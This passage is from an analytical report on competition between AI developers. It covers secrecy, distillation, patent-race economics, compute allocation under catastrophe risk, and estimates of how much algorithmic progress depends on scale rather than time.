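V3 also does not show that DeepSeek's methods were better than the best secret ones. Llama is a convenient comparison because Meta published its chip-hours, but the developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish theirs. Epoch AI estimates that R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much, but it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. Because DeepSeek published its methods, richer competitors can adopt them in turn.

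### Secrecy, restricted access and delay

The simplest defence against copying is to stop publishing. According to Situational Awareness, the leading AI laboratories had done so by 2024. Aschenbrenner thought they could protect their methods much better by vetting and monitoring the few dozen people who need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

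Secrecy can also slow the leader's own research. Aschenbrenner argued that American developers should accept a 10% slowdown, because progress at 90% speed is worth more to the country than progress that rivals steal immediately. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much copying the secrecy prevents. This original calculation uses the worked example, where the leader starts with 4.0 times the follower's effective compute at m = 1.

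| Effect of security on copying | Ratio if research does not slow | Ratio if the leader's research is 10% less productive |
|---|---|---|
| m falls from 1 to 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Copying stops completely | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Halving the copying rate gains the leader little if it lowers productivity by 10%, and nothing if it lowers productivity by about 15%. Stopping all copying would be worth such a loss, but it requires closing every channel, including those a company opens by selling access to its models.

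A developer can sell access to a model while hiding its reasoning trace, the text it generates to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI did this with o1, showing customers only a summary of the trace. A competitor can then train on the answers but not on the steps that led to them. Other developers still built reasoning models within months, so hiding the traces did not conceal that the approach worked.

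Distillation is difficult to prevent by limiting each customer's use of a model, because it needs so little data. The 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1 correspond to 400,000 exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, about 3% of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. A limit would have to stop small campaigns without restricting ordinary customers.

Giving access only to selected customers is more effective, but the leader loses sales. Epoch AI expects that this restriction could make it hard for developers with little compute to keep up through distillation. Developers that release open weights can also hold back their strongest models. Alibaba, for example, publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024.

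A leader can also release its models later. If its effective compute grows 12-fold a year and it waits three months, competitors can only distil a model that is 1.9-fold behind its best one. The leader loses three months of sales, but it can use the new model for its own research before release. Delaying release does not protect against theft or departing employees who know the method.

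## Whether leaders or followers invest more in research

The equations so far take research effort as given, usually as a fixed share of a developer's compute. But developers choose how much to invest in research, and their position in the race affects what they gain from it. Extra effort by followers can make up for some of the chips they lack, while extra effort by leaders widens the gap in methods beyond what the compute ratio alone would produce. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1960s, mostly for firms competing for a patent.

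### What an invention is worth to each firm

Suppose an incumbent has a market to itself and earns $60 million a year, while a challenger earns nothing. Either could invent a better product. If the incumbent does, it keeps the market and earns $80 million a year. If the challenger does, the two firms compete and earn $30 million a year each.

The invention would bring the incumbent only $20 million a year more than it earns now, because the new product would replace one that already earns $60 million. The challenger has nothing to replace and would gain $30 million. Kenneth Arrow described this difference in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that Arrow concluded that a monopolist safe from competition has less reason to invent a cheaper production process than a firm in a competitive market, provided that the inventor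 can keep imitators out.

But the incumbent may be unable to keep things as they are. If the challenger is about to invent the product, the incumbent will earn $80 million a year by getting it first and $30 million otherwise. With $50 million a year at stake, it would pay more for the invention than the challenger. The incumbent has more at stake whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together, here $80 million against $60 million.

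### Certain and uncertain inventions

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that the threat from a challenger leads incumbents to invest more. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, describes their model as a bidding game in which each firm names a research budget and the higher bidder is certain to get the patent. The challenger in the example would bid up to the equivalent of $30 million a year. The incumbent can outbid it and still be better off than if it lost the patent, so the monopoly persists. The incumbent might not use the patent, since the main purpose of holding it is to keep the challenger out.

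Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached the opposite conclusion by modeling invention as uncertain, so that a larger research budget only raises a firm's chance of succeeding soon. The incumbent keeps its old profit until some firm succeeds, and its own research brings that profit to an end sooner. In her model, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time.

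This original calculation applies both arguments to the example at a 10% interest rate, so $30 million a year forever is worth $300 million today. It shows what the incumbent would gain by inventing the product today instead of doing no research. In the middle column, both firms can sell after the challenger succeeds. In the right column, the new product is so good that its inventor takes the whole market and earns $80 million a year.

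| When the challenger will succeed, on average | Incumbent's gain if both can sell | Incumbent's gain if the inventor takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $200 million | $200 million |
| In 20 years | $300 million | $400 million |
| In 10 years | $350 million | $500 million |
| In 1 year | $473 million | $745 million |
| Immediately | $500 million | $800 million |
| *Challenger's own gain* | *$300 million* | *$800 million* |

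If both can sell, the incumbent gains more than the challenger as soon as it expects the challenger to succeed within 20 years. If the invention is drastic, meaning that the inventor takes the whole market, the incumbent gains less than the challenger as long as it has any existing profit to lose. Under Arrow's definition, a new process is drastic if it is so cheap that the inventor's most profitable price is below the old cost of production. An AI model would be drastic if hardly anyone would pay what it costs to run the older ones.

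The disagreement therefore depends on two assumptions, about whether the old profit can last for a while and how much of it remains after a rival succeeds. According to Vickers, Gilbert and Newbery disputed this explanation and attributed the difference to the order in which the firms commit to their budgets. Vickers concluded that no assumption about the order is fully satisfactory when each firm can choose only once.

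Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed to another hidden assumption, that nobody can sell a patent. In the example, a challenger that won the patent could sell it to the incumbent at any price between $300 million and $500 million, and both would be better off. The incumbent therefore doesn't need to win the race itself. Salant argued that if firms can sell patents, an entrant that is better at research than the incumbent always wins.

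### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) presents three models in which firms can continue or give up as the race unfolds. These models can show how rivals respond to each other during a race, which a single bid cannot.

In the simplest model, a firm's chance of success rises with the time it has spent on research. Research would be profitable for a single firm, but if two firms both continued until the end, each would expect a loss. A one-day head start is then enough to make the rival give up.

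The argument works backwards from a later point in the race. With enough experience, either firm would find it worthwhile to continue even against an active rival. The leader reaches that point first and will never quit afterwards. The follower would still expect a loss from continuing at that point, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never starts, even if its odds of winning would be almost as good as the leader's.

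The follower has a reason to stay if it can overtake the leader. This is possible when the race has stages and luck decides who completes them. Suppose that a patent is worth $100 million and requires a preliminary discovery followed by development. Each stage takes a firm two years on average. The first costs $15 million a year and the second $20 million. With a 10% interest rate, a firm that is alone in the second stage expects to earn

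(0.5 × 100 − 20) ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = $50 million

If both firms are in that stage, each expects

(0.5 × 100 − 20) ÷ (0.1 + 2 × 0.5) = $27 million

While both competitors are still looking for the preliminary discovery, each has a 0.5 chance per year of gaining $50 million, which is worth more than the $15 million it spends. Both therefore compete, even if one has been searching longer. Once one of them makes the discovery, the other has a 0.5 chance per year of gaining only $27 million. This is worth less than the $15 million it would spend, so it gives up.

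A follower can also overtake if the leader learns of the follower's progress too late. In the third model, firms see each other's research only after a delay. Each can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose that the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 10 and a double step costs 30. The leader has one step left and the follower two. If the leader always took a single step, the follower would take a double step and draw level. If the leader always took a double step, the follower would give up, and the leader would have wasted the extra money. In equilibrium, each firm therefore chooses at random. The leader takes a double step 40% of the time, and so does the follower, which otherwise quits. The follower wins 12% of such races.

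A follower that is two or more steps behind quits immediately. Fudenberg and colleagues show that halving the delay in seeing a rival's progress halves the lead that makes a follower quit. As the delay shrinks to nothing, any lead is enough to make the follower quit. Secrecy about progress can keep a follower in the race, because a leader that saw every acceleration at once could always respond in time.

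### Why leaders may work harder

Firms in these models can do little except quit or carry on. Vickers also studied a kind of tug-of-war, in which each firm sets its effort continuously and the first to get a certain number of stages ahead wins. Both firms compete hard when they are close. After one gets ahead, both reduce their efforts but never stop, and the leader becomes very likely to win.

A small original version shows why. The prize is worth 100 and goes to the first firm that is two steps ahead. A firm's chance of completing a step is proportional to its effort, the cost of effort rises with its square, and interest is zero. The equilibrium values are:

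| Position | Value to the firm | Value of its next step | Effort (follower = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 62 | 38 | 2 |
| Level | 24 | 38 | 2 |
| One step behind | 5 | 19 | 1 |

The leader wins the race if it completes the next step first, whereas the follower would only draw level, after which both firms would spend heavily. The leader therefore puts in twice as much effort as the follower. It wins the next step two times out of three and the whole race five times out of six.

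In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and Vickers found the same pattern in races with a fixed finishing line. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows. Their earlier work, which Vickers summarises, adds that a follower can be further behind before it should give up if it values the prize more, is more patient or is better at research.

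In 1993, Christopher Budd, Harris and Vickers modelled a rivalry with no finishing line, in which two firms earn profits continuously while the gap between them changes. They found that one of the main forces moves the firms towards the gap at which their joint profit is highest. Suppose that a slightly wider gap would raise the leader's profit by 5 and lower the follower's by 2. The leader would spend up to 5 to widen the gap and the follower only up to 2 to prevent it, so the gap would tend to grow. If the follower stood to lose 8 instead, it would spend more than the leader, and the gap would tend to shrink. Differences in research costs can work against this tendency.

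In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent also wins because a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined. Vickers found that fierce competition in the product market can let one firm become increasingly dominant, because evenly matched rivals earn so little, while milder competition can lead to frequent changes of leadership. If AI developers with equally good models would end up in a price war, a developer with a small lead would therefore have a strong reason to extend it.

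### Drawing level before overtaking

In 2001, Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers published a model of economic growth in which rival firms innovate step by step, so a laggard has to draw level with the leader before it can overtake. In a simpler version, which Aghion and other colleagues published in 2005, a leader can get only one step ahead because the laggard can always copy the leader's previous technology. A leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none.

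The model assigns a value to each of the three positions a firm can be in. Interest on that value equals what the firm earns and can expect to gain or lose in a year:

- **Ahead:** the leader's profit, minus the chance that the laggard draws level times the value the leader would lose.
- **Level:** the profit of a level firm, minus its research cost, plus its chance of getting ahead times the gain, minus its rival's chance of getting ahead times the loss.
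- **Behind:** the laggard's profit, minus its research cost, plus its chance of drawing level times the gain.

Firms increase their research until one more unit costs as much as it is expected to bring in. In this numerical case, the leader earns 1 a year, level firms earn 0.2 each and a laggard earns nothing. Completing an average of n steps a year costs n²/2 a year, and interest is negligible. A laggard can also draw level by copying, without doing research.

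| Laggard's chance per year of drawing level by copying | Steps a year from a level firm's research | Steps a year from a laggard's research | Share of time the firms are level | Steps a year by which the frontier advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 20% | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 27% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 50% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 86% | 0.44 |

In every row, a level firm innovates at least twice as fast as a laggard. The level firm can escape competition and raise its profit from 0.2 to 1, while the laggard can only reach a position that earns 0.2 and requires expensive research. Easier copying makes both firms do less research because a lead doesn't last as long, but it also keeps them level more of the time, and level firms do the most research. The frontier therefore moves fastest with a moderate amount of copying. This matches a general result of the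 2001 paper, that a little imitation nearly always speeds up growth and too much slows it down.

Milder competition between level firms also has two opposing effects. If level firms earned 0.5 each instead of 0.2, with a copying chance of 0.3, each would innovate 0.74 times a year instead of 1.00. A laggard would speed up from 0.46 to 0.58, because drawing level would be worth more. In the 2005 paper, Aghion and colleagues found that innovation among British firms first rose and then fell as competition intensified. They explained this inverted U by the same two effects, since fiercer competition spurs level firms but discourages laggards.

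In this reference's spillover equation, the copying rate m affects the gap only directly. If developers choose how much research to do as these firms do, easier copying also reduces what they spend on research, so a forecaster cannot raise m and keep everything else the same.

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, Piazza and Zheng (2019) assume instead that a follower one step behind can overtake the leader at the same cost as the leader's own next step. A follower two steps behind finds research so expensive that it stops. They justify this partly by the need to invent around the leader's patents and partly by the time a follower needs to learn.

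Under this assumption, one more success puts a leader with a small lead out of the follower's reach, which gives it a reason to do research largely apart from the value of better products. Both firms can then stop doing research, and the lead wears off at a slow, fixed rate until the follower is one step behind again. If the lead takes ten years on average to wear off, and a threatened leader takes two and a half years on average to succeed, the industry is contested only 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% of the time. Piazza and Zheng find that research by leaders lowers the overall rate of progress, because it speeds up innovation while a lead is small but produces long periods without any.

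### How leaders' spending changes with their lead

Piazza and Zheng compared this pattern with the financial accounts of American companies from 1962 to 2018. They selected the ten industries that spend the most on research relative to sales, and followed every firm that had the largest market share in its industry in at least one year. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and for changes common to all firms in a given year.

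A firm's research spending first rises with its market share and then falls, with an estimated peak at a share of about 66%. A firm that goes from 20% to 40% of the market roughly triples its research spending, while one that goes from 65% to 85% cuts it by about a quarter. Spending also rises for about the first 21 years of a firm's leadership and declines afterwards.

The rising part of this curve is weak evidence about incentives, since a firm that sells more can also afford more research. The falling part is more informative, because spending declines while the firm's market share is still growing. But market share is a rough measure of technological lead, and firms with shares that high may differ in other ways. The sample also includes only firms that became leaders at some point, and only up to their last year in the lead, so it cannot show whether a leader outspends its closest follower.

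Across all industries, leaders accounted for 23% of research spending and 20% of sales, so they spent slightly more than their size would suggest. But *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three studies, by Khanna, by Lerner, and by Czarnitzki and Kraft, which found that challengers have a stronger incentive to innovate than firms defending a lead. The two findings are compatible if challengers spend more relative to their size and leaders spend more in total.

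Gilbert reviewed the wider literature and found modest support for the idea that large firms gain more from better production processes, because the savings grow with the amount they produce. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly encourages innovation and some evidence that competition does.

### Incentives and means in AI

A gain in algorithmic efficiency, like a better production process, is worth more to a developer that operates at a larger scale. Suppose the leader spends $3 billion a year on compute and the follower spends $1 billion. A method that saves 10% of compute is worth $300 million a year to the leader and $100 million to the follower. If the method costs $200 million to find and remains useful for a year, only the leader has a reason to look for it. This advantage depends on developers being unable to sell their methods to others. They could in principle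 license them, but without patents they would have trouble keeping customers from passing the methods on.

The argument that a small lead makes rivals quit applies less well to AI. It requires a market too small to support two firms that both keep doing research, whereas several AI developers can sell models at the same time. A government that wants to avoid depending on a leading foreign developer may also fund a domestic one that would otherwise lose money. And developers often learn about a rival's progress only when it releases a model, and this kind of delay keeps followers in the race.

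Developers also differ in means, which the patent-race models mostly assume away. A follower with a strong incentive still has only so many chips, and it needs them for training and for customers as well as for research. In the worked example, the leader has 3 units of compute and the follower has 1. Suppose that both use 10% for training, and that the follower tries to catch up by using 60% for research while the leader uses 30%:

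| Use of compute | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Training | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Customers | 1.8 | 0.3 |

The leader still does 1.5 times as much research. If neither copies the other, the leader's methods end up 1.5^0.8 = 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's, instead of 2.4 times, and the ratio of effective compute falls from 7.2 to 4.1. To match the leader's research, the follower would have to use 90% of its compute for it and could not serve any customers.

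Even at 60%, the follower has a sixth as much compute for customers as the leader. If customers bring in the same revenue per unit of compute, and developers pay for new chips from revenue, the compute ratio of 3 will grow, much as in Sytsma's reinvestment loop. The follower can therefore devote a larger share of its compute to research than the leader does only while investors or a government cover the difference in revenue. This is easier when copying takes little compute, because the follower can then shift some of its research compute to customers.

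### A model of how developers divide their compute

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the economics of contests to this division. The paper is a companion to *Agreements Have a Clock* and models three identical developers. Each divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. The safety share is fixed at 5%. Each developer chooses the share for capabilities research once, and the rest goes to serving customers.

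The race runs from the first AI system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's compute doubles every six months, and AI makes research ten times as productive by the end. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress at a given moment. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% therefore increases the time to arrival only from 18 months to 22.1.

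Developers want to arrive early because they discount future profits by 0.25% a month and because an earlier arrival improves their odds of winning a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's final value. A one-year lead over two tied rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. But a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI would destroy every developer's stake, and slower research leaves more time to learn about safety. Each developer considers only the third of the added danger that it bears itself.

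Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario by AI Futures Project, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. He also assumes that competing developers use half of their compute for research (the 50% in the first row below), and then calculates how much a head start must matter to make that choice rational. The other rows show what the model implies when one feature changes.

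| Case | Compute used for research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets every share | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two competing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five competing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
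| A head start matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The contest for the prize explains most of the difference in risk between competition and the common rule, which maximises the developers' joint payoff. The share depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after developers already count all the danger they add closes only 39%. The average is 65% when the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% when that risk is 25%.

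A developer that slows down alone achieves little. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. Higher safety spending does not end the race either. With a safety share of 25%, developers raise their research share to 75% and leave nothing for customers. Gan therefore argues that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, would not slow the race.

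The research shares are extremely sensitive to the assumed value of a head start, as the last two rows show. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of a head start makes developers choose a 50% research share. The paper explains how competition could drive up research spending, but its percentages are therefore a weak guide to what real developers will do.

Sharing drastically slows research in this model. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the developers together would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. A model in which developers produce shared progress could therefore be wrong to keep research spending constant as sharing increases. But the slowdown is this large because of the danger of catastrophe, which gives developers a strong reason to slow down once they cannot win the prize by being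 early. This model also leaves out the more familiar problem that each developer would like the others to pay for research that everyone can use.

Developers in the model also lose no revenue by doing research, since serving customers adds nothing to their payoff. Danger is their only reason to limit it. A real company that used 95% of its compute for research and the other 5% for safety would have none left to serve customers, so it would need outside money to keep doubling its compute.

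The paper assumes three identical developers, so it does not address whether a leader or a follower would try harder. This report's own rough calculation uses the paper's formula for the prize. When all three are level, arriving a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff by 2.5% through better odds of winning. When one developer leads two level rivals by a year, the gain is 2.1% for the leader and 2.3% for each follower. The followers would then have a slightly stronger incentive than the leader, and all three would have a weaker one than if they were level. In the tug-of-war, by contrast, the leader tries twice as hard, because its next step can end the race. In the rough calculation, the incentives differ so little that a leader with three times the compute would still do far more research than either follower.

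## Evidence on whether algorithmic progress follows time or compute

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from released models. They estimate how much the growth in training compute should have improved these models and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods, much as economists measure productivity growth as the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. These estimates show how much more capability developers get from the same compute, but not what caused the gain.

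### Estimates of the yearly gain

To calculate the remainder, researchers need each model's training compute, its release date and a measure of its capability. Some pick a capability level and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Others fit a single equation to all the models, predicting capability from compute and date.

The best-known estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They assumed that efficiency grows exponentially with time and that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Their estimate is not evidence that progress follows time rather than compute, because their equation makes time the only driver of progress.

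Epoch AI compares this figure with estimates from 2025 by Whitfill and colleagues, by Aaron Scher, and by Ho, Denain and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI also adds its own guess from February 2026.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
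| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold (10-fold and 20-fold by other methods) | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI's guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Only Epoch AI's guess is meant to cover all stages of training. The others mostly reflect pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because developers disclose little about the compute they use afterwards.

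The ranges are wide because there are few data. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The fitted equations also rely on the false assumption that developers have equally good methods. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimates in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

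Epoch AI calculates a lower figure, an algorithmic gain of two- to fivefold a year, from a single comparison of two models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3 in 2020, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Epoch AI guesses that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, but finds this hard to reconcile with what developers changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' algorithms do not look that different. One explanation is better data, since developers now filter web text heavily and add text generated by other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. This figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so some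 of what counts as efficiency is computation done by training other models.

Progress through data doesn't fit neatly into either the free or the compute-driven account, because developers buy much of it. Surge AI, a supplier of training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. A follower with little money could lack such data even if every algorithm were public.

### Old and new designs at different scales

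The other explanation is that some methods become more valuable as models grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training old and new designs side by side. They started from the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 estimate implied, or about 2.5-fold a year.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to measure its contribution. They took a transformer (the design behind today's language models) with only 3.6 million parameters, put older components back one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

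| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Less than 1.05-fold |

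If the separate gains multiplied, training with four components reverted together should have needed 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component performs worse in a modern design than it did alongside the components it was built to work with. Even with generous estimates from the literature for methods they did not test, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

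They then varied the amount of compute. They trained transformers alongside long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading language models before the transformer appeared in 2017, and fitted the equation

loss − 1.9 = B × C^(−a)

where 1.9 is the floor and B is a constant for each design. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed six to eight times as much compute as the transformer, depending on the version of the paper. At a loss of 4.4, it needed about 26 times as much. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so the improvements since then hardly changed the slope.

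Another gain that depends on scale came from changing how compute is divided between model size and data. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended increasing both roughly threefold for the same increase in compute. A developer following Kaplan's advice instead needs more compute to reach the same performance, by a factor that grows with scale but stays below ten for most training runs of practical interest.

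The revised version of the paper estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold when extrapolated to the compute of large models in 2023, down from 6,930-fold in the first version, from November 2025. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352-fold and the Chinchilla rebalancing for 3.7-fold. Together, they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes about 2.6-fold. The revised total is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times as large, and better data and many small improvements might explain the difference.

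Gundlach and colleagues conclude that growth in compute, rather than time, may explain most algorithmic progress. Once someone has invented the transformer, its advantage over the LSTM grows with each larger training run, even if nobody discovers anything new. Measured efficiency then rises smoothly from year to year, as it would if researchers were steadily inventing better algorithms.

The measured rate also depends on the older method used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same modern design, including a mixture of experts. These models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, whatever their size. Rapid progress measured against an old design therefore does not show that today's developers are finding better methods.

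### Objections to the extrapolation

The scaling experiments ran for three days on eight GPUs. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so applying their results to models trained with 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating by at least five orders of magnitude. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's recommendation partly to the small size of his models, so this extrapolation may also be unreliable.

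Gundlach and colleagues respond by testing how much their estimate depends on the measured difference between the two exponents. If that difference is 25% smaller or larger, and the loss at 10^16 FLOP stays the same, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of it. The size of the gain is therefore very uncertain, but the two changes' large share of it is less uncertain, provided that both designs continue along their fitted curves.

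Another objection is that the LSTMs might have scaled better with different settings. Researchers spent years learning to scale transformers but never gave LSTMs the same attention. In response, Gundlach and colleagues note that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their single-layer one, and that a 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers. However, a 2022 comparison of several designs, including a hybrid of LSTM and transformer, found that their losses fell at similar rates as training data increased.

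The experiments also leave out data quality and everything after pre-training. By one estimate, the shift to reasoning models alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Epoch AI adds that, by early 2026, capabilities had improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more easily than scale does. Epoch AI still gives the experimental result considerable weight, partly because earlier evidence had suggested that some designs scale better than others.

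Two developers competing today both know the Chinchilla result, and neither uses LSTMs, so the most important question for them is whether new methods also depend on scale. The 2017-style and modern transformers have nearly equal exponents, which suggests that the improvements since 2017 help large and small models about equally. But these experiments did not cover newer mixture-of-experts recipes, or reinforcement learning, where Epoch AI cites evidence that better algorithms can make the slope steeper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the history as only weak evidence that extrapolating past progress is a mistake.

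### Methods that a small developer would reject

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) looks at major methods from roughly the past decade, including the transformer. It calls a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm until a developer has enough compute.

From published results, they estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixtures of experts and 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention, which lets each piece of text attend to only some of the earlier ones. They classified all three as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of only about 1.7-fold each for layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, which they classified as compute-independent. Josephson, a co-author, guesses that compute-dependent methods account for about 99% of the total gain.

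These estimates combine very different comparisons. The upper figure for mixtures of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, models that also differ in hardware and other methods. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed more controlled comparisons and put the gain from mixtures of experts at twofold or less.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In this table, a value below 1 means the method increased the compute needed.

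| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary encoding together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention and multi-query attention did less harm in the larger model, as the classification predicts, but neither saved compute. Even this result is uncertain, because both reached a lower final loss than the unmodified larger model, which is hard to reconcile with their saving no compute. The supposedly compute-independent methods also depended on scale, but their combined gain roughly halved in the larger model. If the gain kept shrinking with scale, sharing these methods would help a follower with small models more than the leader. However, two model sizes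 are too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped each run after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size model needs.

The experiment shows how a developer with little compute might overlook a good method. A developer who had enough compute to train only the smaller model would have concluded that sparse attention nearly doubles the compute needed for training. A method that depends on scale can therefore favour the leader, who is more likely to recognise its value and also gains more from using it.

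Tom Davidson has questioned the first of these advantages, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress did not slow when fewer developers could afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most outsiders have. If Josephson is right, the leader does not need to test everything at full scale to keep its advantage.

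### How a shared method can help the leader more

The leader's greater benefit follows from the scaling equation. This original calculation assumes that both developers switch on the same day from an old method with exponent a1 to a new one with exponent a2. To match a model trained with compute C and the new method, a developer still using the old one would need

constant × C^(a2/a1)

The efficiency gain is this amount divided by C, so it grows in proportion to C^(a2/a1 − 1). The constant is the same for both developers and cancels in the ratio of their effective compute:

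leader's effective compute ÷ follower's = k^(a2/a1)

With k = 3 and a2/a1 = 1.2, the ratio is 3^1.2 = 3.7. Both developers know the method and use it equally well, but the leader's efficiency gain is 1.25 times the follower's. With the exponents Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers and LSTMs, a2/a1 is 1.39 and the ratio is 4.6.

These ratios use the old method as the baseline. If both developers use the new method, the follower still needs only three times its compute to match the leader, but the effect of that threefold difference on loss changes. With the fitted exponents, the follower would have 7.6% more removable loss than the leader if both used LSTMs, and 10.8% more if both used transformers. The absolute difference in loss can still shrink, because transformers leave both developers with less loss to remove.

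The lag also changes if scale explains part of the measured progress. In the worked example, efficiency grows threefold a year and training compute fourfold. If a2/a1 is 1.2, the growth in compute alone raises efficiency 4^0.2 = 1.32-fold a year, and new methods contribute the remaining 2.3-fold. The follower's lag is then ln 3.7 ÷ ln 12 = 0.53 years, or 6.4 months, instead of 5.3. The follower's shortage of compute lengthens its lag because less of the yearly progress is independent of compute.

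Forethought considers the influence of scale-dependent methods moderate evidence that efforts to limit algorithmic progress will not work without limits on compute. If governments stopped developers from looking for new methods, developers could still become more efficient by training larger models with the methods they have.

### Causes that grew together

It is hard to tell from past data how much of the threefold gain came from scale, because all the possible causes grew at the same time. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, training compute, the supply of AI chips and the staff of leading developers have all at least doubled every year. Plotted on a logarithmic scale against time, each follows roughly a straight line, so an equation fitted to past progress can use any one of them, or time itself, in place of the others.

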